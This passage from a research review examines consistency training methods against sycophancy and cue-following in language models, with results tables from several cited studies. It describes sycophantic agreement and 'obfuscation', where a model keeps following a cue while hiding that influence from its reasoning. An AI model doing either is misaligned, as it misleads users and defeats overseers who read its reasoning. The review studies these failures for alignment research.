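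Their argument depends on the model not mentioning the cue. They read 1,040 responses that followed a bias and found that for seven of the nine bias types, none acknowledged it. When the user suggested an answer, GPT-3.5 before BCT acknowledged the influence in 4 percent of the cases where it gave that answer, and the BCT model never did. BCT thus makes explanations more faithful by removing a hidden influence. An explanation such as "I chose E because you suggested it" would also be faithful by this standard, but BCT doesn't teach the model to disclose any influence that remains.

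A model can answer consistently with and without a biasing cue and still give unfaithful explanations. For example, a model that tends to choose the longest option and then invents a justification could give the same answer and the same false explanation whether or not the prompt includes the user's guess, so BCT would leave both unchanged.

A developer can use BCT against an influence only if they can write the prompt without it. If the influence is a user's guess, they can delete the sentence that states it. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that answer order can't be removed, because the options have to appear in some order. A majority vote over the model's answers to several orderings might supply a training target instead.

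### Side effects and untested cases

Accuracy on clean prompts fell only slightly after BCT, from 62.9 to 61.5 percent. It fell to 61.1 percent for the control, so the loss probably came from fine-tuning the model on its own outputs and not from the cues. Scores on a general instruction-following benchmark did not decline.

Accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent on tasks where the model has to follow instructions that look like mistakes, such as copying out a sequence that contains small errors. The control scored 49.5 percent. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model learned to ignore misleading suggestions from users and extended this to instructions that only seemed misleading.

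The training also failed to make the model more consistent across paraphrases. The researchers asked each of 600 questions in ten ways and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if all ten agree and 1.16 bits if they split seven, two and one. The average was 1.01 bits for untrained GPT-3.5 and 1.10 bits for both the BCT model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so lower entropy was possible. The model had learned to resist several kinds of cue, but it had not learned a general rule to keep its answer when the prompt changes without adding evidence.

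These results also come from a single old model. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) tests BCT on two newer models, and *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares BCT with training on internal activations.

The biggest gap in the original tests is that whenever a cue suggested a specific answer, that answer was wrong. A model that rejected every suggestion would have scored at least as well as one that judged each suggestion on its merits. The "Are you sure?" test has the same weakness, because it includes only questions that the model first answered correctly. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though users sometimes ask "Are you sure?" because they have noticed a real mistake. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines the difference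 between resisting cues and choosing which ones to follow.

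## Matching activations, attention and answer rates instead of text

BCT controls what a model writes in response to a cued prompt but not how it processes the cue. It affects every part of the response, including whether the model mentions the cue. Several newer methods also use the clean prompt as the reference but match something other than a fixed text.

### Activation consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* introduced activation consistency training (ACT). As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. ACT trains the model to produce nearly the same numbers with the cue as without it. The loss is

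$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{cued}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{clean}) \big\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the residual stream at token *t* after layer *l*, θ stands for the weights being trained and θ₀ for the weights before training. If two of the activations are 1.0 and 0.2 on the clean prompt and 0.4 and 1.0 on the cued one, their squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

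The clean activations are a frozen target. If training could change them too, it could reduce the loss by moving them towards the cued activations, or by making all activations alike, much as the divergence penalty alone led the X-ray model to answer "Yes" to everything.

The two prompts also differ in length, so ACT compares only the longest run of tokens that both end with. If the user's guess comes before the question, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?", this run covers the whole question. If the guess comes last, the run contains only a few formatting tokens. The researchers first tried matching every position, but training became unstable.

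They hoped that constraining the model's computation would work better than constraining its output. ACT also needs no target responses, because the loss covers only the prompt. However, it requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outside users.

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggested the idea could work. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a clean prompt and used them to replace its activations on the cued prompt, a technique called activation patching. Without patching, the untrained model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when the researchers patched every layer and prompt token, and to 65 percent when they patched only layer 20.

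The 86 percent is not very surprising, since replacing nearly all of the model's information about a prompt is almost the same as giving it the clean prompt. Gemma 2 2B gets 61 percent of these questions right without a cue. If its errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13 percent of the time anyway, close to the 14 percent that remained. The single-layer result is more informative because the cue could still act through the other layers. Patching shows that matching activations would help, but not that training can make them match.

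### ACT compared with BCT and outdated targets

The main experiment used four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, with its reasoning mode off. The researchers compared ACT with BCT and two other methods. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more likely relative to another. The preferred response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the other was its answer to the cued prompt. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 responses from Chua and colleagues' original study.

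The first percentage in each table cell is how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on the same MMLU questions without a cue.

| Model | Untrained | GPT-3.5 targets | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
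| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

The researchers conclude that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well. This is fair for the Gemma models, but on Gemini, ACT reduced sycophancy by only 0.7 points, which could be chance, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. BCT reduced sycophancy by 3.2 points and accuracy by 1.2. DPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini, which it made much more sycophantic. The methods were also tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. BCT stopped many more of these than ACT but also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

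The researchers say they were wrong to expect that ACT would either be too hard to train or clearly beat BCT. The two methods seem to work differently. Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT increased the distance between its clean and cued activations, while training it with ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Matching activations is therefore not necessary for resisting a cue.

The GPT-3.5 column shows the danger of stale training targets: training on GPT-3.5's responses lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. Reusing old responses saves work, but they may be worse than what the current model would write (capability staleness) or follow guidelines that the developer has since changed (specification staleness). BCT avoids both problems by generating its targets from the current model just before training.

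The damage depends on how stale the targets are and which model learns from them. Of the three larger Gemma models, one gained slightly in accuracy and the other two lost less than two points. In an experiment on refusing harmful requests, training on targets from the previous generation of models resulted in MMLU accuracy only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than training on fresh targets. So a developer may lose little by reusing old data if it came from a model of similar quality and the guidelines haven't changed.

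### Matching where the model attends

A cue can affect how a model processes the rest of the prompt only through attention. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, therefore trained the attention weights on the clean and cued prompts to match. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. Their loss is the JS divergence between a head's weights on the two prompts, averaged over heads, layers and the tokens the prompts share.

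Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a number in the question and 0.2 to another word on the clean prompt. With the cue present, it gives them 0.5 and 0.2, and gives the cue the other 0.3. If we give the cue zero weight on the clean prompt, the JS divergence is 0.12. The KL divergence of the cued weights from the clean ones would be infinite, which is one reason to prefer JS.

Gautam and colleagues also tried matching activations inside the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. They compared these methods with ACT and BCT on five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The first two result columns show the percentage of the original biased reasoning rate that remained after training. The last column shows the sycophancy rate on a separate Anthropic benchmark, where a model with no sycophancy would score 50.

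| What training matches | Held-out training-style prompts | Cued MMLU questions | Anthropic benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Response text (BCT) | 78 | 95 | 78 |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| Feed-forward activations | 19 | 10 | 84 |
| Attention weights | 1.9 | 8.5 | 84 |

All three internal methods nearly eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, with little change in accuracy on clean prompts. They reduced sycophancy much less on the Anthropic benchmark, so the models hadn't learned to resist it in general. BCT's better average on that benchmark comes almost entirely from one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose sycophancy rate fell from 92 to 46 percent. The rate fell by five points or less on the other four models.

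The BCT results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. BCT had earlier removed 86 percent of the bias from the trained cue in GPT-3.5, but here it removed only 22 percent on the held-out prompts and made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. The ACT results also conflict. Gautam and colleagues found almost no remaining bias in Gemma 3 4B after ACT, but in the earlier comparison the same model still chose the suggested option 27 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent expected from ordinary errors.

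Differences in training may explain some of this. The earlier study searched for the best learning rate for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues trained every method for one pass over 4,000 prompts with small low-rank adapters. Their table is not enough to conclude that matching internal states is generally better than matching text.

They also argue that the three internal methods work similarly to one another but differently from BCT. In Gemma 3 4B, they measured how each method shifted the average activations on 300 cued questions. The shifts from the three internal methods had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another (1 means identical directions), while BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs. Copying the residual stream from one middle layer of an internally trained model into the untrained model recovered 78 percent of the improvement on questions where training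 had corrected a sycophantic answer.

This is good evidence that the internal methods share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that BCT works differently. BCT had almost no effect on sycophancy in this model, where the biased reasoning rate on MMLU went from 0.520 to 0.524. The comparison may show how successful training differs from unsuccessful training, rather than how BCT works when it succeeds.

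Internal matching also can't correct for text that comes after the tokens being matched. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text can't change its activations. If an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, the prompt's activations stay the same, and there is no difference for matching to remove. BCT can still train the words that follow, and it eliminated the effect of such attacks in Gautam and colleagues' tests. The same limit applies when a user adds a guess after the question, because the guess doesn't change the activations of the question's tokens.

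### Learning from the model's own cued responses

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) returns to matching outputs but changes which responses the model learns from. BCT, like other imitation training, gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, such as reasoning that has started to follow the cue. In on-policy consistency training, the model generates a new response to the cued prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the clean prompt, scores each token of that response.

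The score for a token is

$$\delta_t = \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{cued}) - \ln \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{clean})$$

where π_θ is the model being trained, π₀ is the frozen copy and *y* is the response. Training lowers the average of this score. One of their questions asks how inflation affects saving, and the user insists on C although the answer is D. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.6 with the cue and 0.1 without it, and gives D the rest. Writing C then scores ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and writing D scores ln(0.4/0.9), or −0.81. The average, weighted by how often the model writes each, is 0.75.

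That average is the KL divergence with the cued distribution as *P* and the clean one as *Q*. BCT in effect minimises the KL divergence with *P* and *Q* swapped, which is 0.55 here. BCT mainly penalises a model for giving little probability to what it would have written without the cue, whereas on-policy training penalises it for writing things it would rarely have written without the cue.

Han and colleagues tested three reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion weights. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4 percent of the time before training, 11.2 percent after BCT and 8.1 percent after on-policy training. The biased reasoning rate fell by 36 to 72 percent with BCT and by 76 to 85 percent with on-policy training. The training and test questions were different, but both came from MMLU and had the same format, so these results give little evidence of whether the training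 transfers to new kinds of cue.

BCT also damaged other abilities more than on-policy training did. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions by 15 to 35 points, compared with about 7 points or less for on-policy training. BCT's targets came from the model itself, so capability staleness can't explain the loss. Fresh targets help, but fine-tuning on them can still damage other abilities. On-policy training takes more computation, because the model keeps generating responses during training.

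### Obfuscation and rate matching

A model may write in its reasoning, "The user prefers C, so I'll go with C." A response to the clean prompt would never contain this sentence, so BCT trains the model not to write it. The model could learn to ignore the user's preference, or it could keep choosing C because of that preference and stop saying so. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* calls the second outcome obfuscation. Obfuscation is a particular problem for developers who read a model's reasoning, or have another program read it, to find out what influenced an answer.

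On-policy consistency training should carry the same risk, because the frozen copy would assign a very low probability to a sentence about the user's preference. Han and colleagues measure sycophancy only from final answers, so they wouldn't detect this problem.

Rate matching instead makes only one thing equal between the two prompts, which is how often the model gives the suggested answer. In the terms used here, this rate is the model's belief as read from its choices. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the cued prompt. If *p* is the rate on the cued prompt and *p*₀ the rate on the clean one, each cued response earns

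$$r = -(p - p_0)(T - p)$$

where *T* is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model picks the suggested answer in 40 percent of cued responses and 5 percent of clean ones. A cued response that picks it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that picks something else gets 0.14. If the cued rate fell to 2 percent, below the clean rate, picking the suggested answer would get a small positive reward, so the model isn't rewarded for learning to reject whatever users suggest. The reward doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning.

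The reference can also be the average rate over several prompts, none of them clean. In principle, this extends consistency training to influences that a developer can't delete and BCT can't handle, such as the order of the answer options. This remains untested because all the experiments used a clean prompt as the reference.

The researchers compared rate matching with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer and tested on six of the cue types from Chua and colleagues' study, with very hard questions from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark. Their main measure was the share of questions on which the model gave the suggested answer with the cue but not without it. Among those questions, they also measured verbalisation, the share of responses containing text that would make no sense without the cue.

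Both methods reduced switching on the trained cue, and BCT reduced it more. On the other five cues, they reduced it about equally in Llama. In gpt-oss-20b, rate matching reduced switching on those cues, while BCT made no significant difference on average, mainly because it made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted as its own earlier reply. BCT substantially reduced verbalisation in both models, both on the trained cue and on average across the others. Rate matching did not significantly reduce verbalisation on any of the other cues, and the average rose slightly in gpt-oss-20b. It did reduce verbalisation on the trained cue in that model, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect verbalisation.

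The switching measure counts many switches that happen by chance. It uses one response to each prompt, so a model that gives an option a probability of 0.2 with or without the cue would appear to switch to it on 16 percent of questions. The models were right only 10 to 18 percent of the time on these questions, so they were probably guessing often. Chance switches could also distort the verbalisation results. If training removes most of the cue's influence, a larger share of the remaining switches happen by chance, and in those cases the model has no influence to report.

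But that can't fully explain BCT's results. In gpt-oss-20b, verbalisation fell on the other cues even though BCT hadn't reduced average switching, and in Llama, rate matching reduced switching by a similar amount without a significant fall in verbalisation. Verbalisation also stayed close to its original level in a control that applied BCT to clean prompts only. Together these results are fairly strong evidence that BCT's targets cause obfuscation, at least in these two models.

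Rate matching significantly reduced switching after training on only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples. Those 64 questions required 16,384 sampled responses, so rate matching needs less data but more computation. Because the training cue was an argument, rate matching may also have taught the models to dismiss good arguments along with bad ones.

### Training the reasoning to reveal the cue

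Another response to hidden influence is to train the model to disclose it, without trying to remove it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have a second model read the reasoning that the first model wrote for a cued prompt and predict how the first model would answer the prompt without the cue. A correct prediction counts as a sign of faithful reasoning. When the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to reveal the cue's effect, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the misleading one less likely.

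In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut after their husband had said he was saving it, and adds that they don't think it was. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and called the act minor. After training, it still agreed, but it first wrote in its reasoning that the act would typically count as unacceptable and that it was adjusting its answer to the user's view. Anyone who reads the reasoning can therefore see that the answer is sycophantic.

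On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 87 percent of influenced answers, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise score well by attributing every answer to the cue. Disclosure also improved for cues absent from the training data. For Qwen3-235B, a score combining detections and false alarms rose from 35 to 70 percent on these new cues.

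Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on which cues a model should follow. This avoids BCT's assumption that the clean answer is the right target, which is useful when a suggestion might be good evidence. Suppose a manager tells a model that a release will probably be late, and the model raises its estimate of the chance of a delay in response. If the manager can see this in the model's reasoning, they know not to treat the estimate as independent evidence.

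The method worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18 percent of the time, almost as often as cues in favour of an answer did (22 percent). After training that included cues against an answer, the combined score for them rose only from 53 to 57 percent, while the score for cues in favour rose from 34 to 72 percent. A model trained this way might admit that it chose B because the user suggested B, but not that it rejected C because the user doubted C.

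## Telling evidence from irrelevant cues

Consistency training against cues teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." The argument for it is that the cue carries no evidence about the answer, and under Bayes' rule a belief should not change without evidence. A model that changes its answer because of the cue is therefore making a mistake, which the training corrects.

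The first step holds for the randomly chosen suggestions in BCT's training data, but less well for suggestions from people, who usually have some reason for them. The last step also needs checking, because a model trained on worthless hints may learn to ignore useful ones too.

### What a user's guess is worth

Suppose a question has four options, and on the clean prompt a model's token probabilities are 0.60 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. The user then says "B". If this user is right 70 percent of the time and spreads their errors evenly over the other options, the likelihood of hearing "B" is 0.7 when B is correct and 0.1 when any other option is. The posterior for B is

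$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.20}{0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.14}{0.22} \approx 0.64$$

A user who guesses at random says "B" a quarter of the time whatever the answer is, so the posterior stays at 0.20.

| Option | Clean prompt | After "B" from the 70 percent user | After "B" from a random guesser | BCT's target in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
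| C | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

BCT trains the model to keep answering A about 60 percent of the time. This is correct when the user is guessing but wrong when the user is informed, because an informed user's suggestion makes B more than twice as likely as A.

With these priors, B overtakes A if the user is right more than half the time. A more confident model should need stronger evidence to change its answer. If it had started at 0.90 for A and 0.05 for B, the same user's answer would raise B only to 0.27, and A would still lead at 0.69. The update also depends on which mistakes the user tends to make. If B is a common error and the user says "B" whenever they are wrong, B rises from 0.20 only to 0.37, and A stays ahead at 0.47.

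A user who says only "I think the answer is B" doesn't reveal how accurate they are or what errors they tend to make, so the model has to assume something about both. BCT in effect trains the model to assume that every user guesses at random.

### Models already respond to the source

Current models don't treat all suggestions alike. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They chose questions that each model answered correctly, then added a claim that supported the wrong option another model found most plausible. They kept the claim fixed and changed who made it.

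The models followed an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher past accuracy for it. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it adopted the user's claim, which counts against the idea that it agrees mainly to win the user's approval. However, the models gave somewhat more weight to a claim from the user than to one from an unspecified third party.

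These changes are in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are the right size. Checking that would require the model's prior for each option as well as the source's accuracy. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for updates, and they judge an update by the evidence available when the model answers. By that standard, following a source with a good record can be reasonable even though the experimenters made sure that the source was wrong.

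They also found that models that resisted users' claims tended to resist claims from other sources too. In a version where half the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5. For sources that the prompt described as reliable, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. A benchmark that counted only agreement with wrong users would rank Opus 5 far ahead but would not show how rarely Opus 5 took good advice.

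The same link appeared when the researchers kept the model fixed and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Instructions that warned only about deferring to the user also made the models less willing to follow reliable sources. Across the four models, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in willingness to follow reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87. So confidence might not fully explain the difference between models, even though a model that is surer of its answers will change them less whoever is speaking.

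### Separating information from deference

*BASIL* tries to measure how much of a model's response to an opinion is deference to the user. It asks the model for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, then asks again after adding that a named third party believes the outcome will happen. A third version attributes that belief to the user instead, with "I believe". The tasks are forecasting how conversations end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable.

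Suppose a model gives a late release a probability of 0.46 after a bug report, 0.55 after reading that Sam expects a delay, and 0.65 when the user expects one. The log odds rise by 0.36 with Sam's opinion and by another 0.42 with the user's. *BASIL* treats the first rise as a response to information and social influence and the second as sycophancy.

By this measure, the user's opinion shifted Llama 3.2 3B by 0.62 more than a third party's did, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.65. For GPT-4o mini the difference was only 0.08, enough to move 0.50 to 0.52, although a third party's opinion shifted that model by 0.32. A test without the third-party condition would have counted nearly all of GPT-4o mini's response as sycophancy.

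The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger with a common first name. That is reasonable for a moral dilemma from a dataset, but a manager asking about their own team's release probably knows more than Sam, so some of the extra 0.42 could be a sensible update.

*BASIL* also tests whether the user's opinion moves the model further from the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Sometimes the opinion can reduce the error. If Bayes' rule gives 0.46 and a model that updates too little answers 0.37, a user who expects a delay might push the answer to 0.45, cutting the error from 0.09 to 0.01. The researchers found such reductions in models that updated too little and increases in models that updated too much. They call the reductions a compensatory distortion, because the model reaches a better number for the wrong reason.

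These findings partly follow from how they were measured. The researchers looked at cases in which the answer moved towards the user's opinion, and if the answer was already too high, moving it higher can only increase the error. The reference posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, so this measure gives the opinion no value as evidence, even though *BASIL* starts from the premise that an opinion can be evidence.

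The same choice affects the two training methods, which the researchers tested on Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT takes the 600 cases in which the model's answer without an opinion came closest to Bayes' rule, and fine-tunes the model to give that answer in all three versions of the prompt. BayesDPO shows the model two candidate probabilities and trains it to prefer the one closer to the calculated posterior. Neither method uses correct answers, and both set the same target with and without the opinion, so they train the model to ignore opinions as well as to update on the other evidence by Bayes' rule.

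BayesSFT and BayesDPO both reduced the average distance from the Bayesian posterior, but their effect on deference was more mixed. Before training, a third party's opinion barely moved the model (−0.04 in log odds), while the user's moved it by 1.16 more. After BayesSFT, a third party's opinion moved it by 0.66 and the user's by only 0.12 more, so the model gave weight to both speakers and mostly stopped distinguishing between them. When the researchers sampled five answers per question, BayesSFT increased the total effect of the user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34.

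### Correct hints lose their influence too

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* is the most direct test of what consistency training teaches. It compares BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching on the same questions, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

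The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was right for 239 of them. The test used new questions with the same kind of cue and with five other kinds, such as a wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. The table shows how often, in percent, a cue for a wrong option led the model to change an answer it got right without the cue.

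| Training | Gemma: trained cue | Gemma: five other cues | Llama: trained cue | Llama: five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| Attention matching | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

All four methods worked on the trained cue but transferred less well to the others. Llama's average did not change after BCT, but its results on individual cues moved in opposite directions. The model followed planted earlier answers less often (75 percent before training and 58 after) but followed arguments for wrong options more often (51 percent before and 74 after).

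The BCT runs may also help explain why BCT looked so weak in the study by Gautam and colleagues, described in the previous section. The researchers used that study's code but chose learning rates 10 to 100 times higher. Training a Llama model with the original settings removed at most about a third of its wrong-cue following, wherever the cue appeared.

To test whether the training was selective, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly on the clean prompt both before and after training, then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the suggested option, before and after training.

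| Training | Gemma: correct cue | Gemma: wrong cue | Llama: correct cue | Llama: wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Attention matching | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Rate matching | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones under every method. As the researchers had predicted, correct suggestions lost influence in every training run. The researchers had not planned to compare that loss with the loss for wrong suggestions, but several other measures of selectivity gave similar results.

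This happens because every one of these objectives reaches its best value when the model ignores the cue. For Gemma, BCT's target contradicted the suggestion on 144 of the 239 training questions where the suggestion was right, so the model was being trained to reject correct suggestions.

In one sense, the models were right to learn to ignore suggestions. The suggestions in training were correct 20 percent of the time, about as often as a random guess, and a Bayesian would ignore such a source. Ignoring suggestions becomes a fault only when the trained model's users know something about the answer.

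Correct and wrong suggestions also have the same wording, so a model can tell them apart only by combining them with its own partial knowledge of the answer. In the example above, a user who is right 70 percent of the time makes B the best answer by suggesting it. If the same user says "D" instead, D rises only from 0.05 to 0.27, and A is still the most likely answer. The untrained models did little to distinguish the two kinds of suggestion. They followed correct ones on 58 to 66 percent of the questions and wrong ones on 56 to 59 percent, so training had little selectivity to preserve.

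Rate matching on Gemma is a partial exception. Afterwards, the model favoured correct suggestions over incorrect ones more strongly than before, but it accepted only 11 percent of the correct suggestions and 4 percent of the incorrect ones.

### Where the cue appears

The effect of training also depended heavily on where the cue appeared. The researchers put the same suggestions at four points in the prompt and measured what percentage of wrong-cue following each method removed. These are the results for Llama.

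| Training | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Attention matching | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Rate matching | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

ACT and attention matching would barely help a user who pastes in a question and then adds "I think it's B", and BCT would make matters worse. The benefit of these methods fell similarly on Gemma, although BCT still cut wrong-cue following by 40 percent when the cue came just after the options.

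ACT worked less well on cues placed after the options, and the greater initial strength of cues near the end of a prompt doesn't explain why. Among cues that the untrained Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82 percent of the effect of those placed before the options and 17 percent of the effect of those placed after. New wordings made little difference as long as the cue came before the options. The models seem to have learned to discount suggestions based more on their position than on their wording.

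Llama with rate matching held up much better, contrary to the researchers' prediction that every method would fade. Gemma with rate matching also looked robust, but mostly because it favored D. It answered D to 54 percent of clean questions, and a model that favors D will appear to resist any suggestion of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that corrects for this bias, rate matching reduced Gemma's tendency to follow wrong cues placed just after the options by only 18 percent, compared with 36 percent for BCT.

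The original version of BCT varied the cue's position during training. When the researchers did the same, BCT worked in both models when the cue came at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, it lost half its effect when the cue came at the front, and it reduced the influence of correct suggestions more than any other version of BCT. Another version, tested only on Gemma, trained the model on its answers but not on the prompt text. It removed 85 percent of wrong-cue following when the cue came at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue was at the front. It too suppressed correct suggestions at least as much as wrong ones. This version also dropped the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher, so it is unclear which change helped.

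### The attention heads that carry cues

A model that has learned to judge suggestions might process them differently from one that has learned to reject them. To look for such a difference, the researchers used a small set of attention heads they had identified in earlier work. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) describes two kinds of head that affect the answer to a multiple-choice question. When the model is about to answer, "reader" heads attend mainly to the letter of the suggested option. "Writer" heads mostly attend elsewhere but carry much of the cue's effect on the answer.

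In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight of these heads on the cued prompt with their outputs on the clean prompt. This reversed 69 to 92 percent of the errors caused by four kinds of cue: a suggested answer, a planted earlier reply, an irrelevant fact and a mislabelled example. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent. The four kinds of cue therefore seem to work largely through the same few heads, at least in these models.

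The heads exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Gupta and colleagues took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned it on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no cues. It then followed cues in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. These models could become sycophantic without any example that rewarded agreement, although training on human approval may strengthen the tendency. The heads matter much less outside multiple choice, and they contribute only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers.

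After consistency training, most cue-induced errors still depended on the same heads. Restoring the heads' clean-prompt outputs corrected 60 to 91 percent of those errors, depending on the method and model, while restoring random heads corrected at most 12 percent. To find where training had changed the model, the researchers copied groups of attention layers from the trained model into the untrained one. For ACT and attention matching, each of the two groups below the circuit reproduced between 49 and 73 percent of the corrections, and the layers above it reproduced at most 8 percent. Training had apparently weakened the signal that reached the heads without changing how the heads worked.

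A model must let suggestions influence its answers to accept the 70 percent user's "B", so that influence is not a defect in itself. The more important question is whether good evidence and bad suggestions influence answers through the same mechanism. Shapira and colleagues tested this by setting 1,000 weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using only examples of sycophancy to choose the weights. The models became less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on general tasks, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. They could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the change did not damage learning from context in general.

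When the researchers instead chose the weights using examples of following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but because the overlap is only partial, it may be possible to weaken one without weakening the other.

### Targets that allow for correct cues

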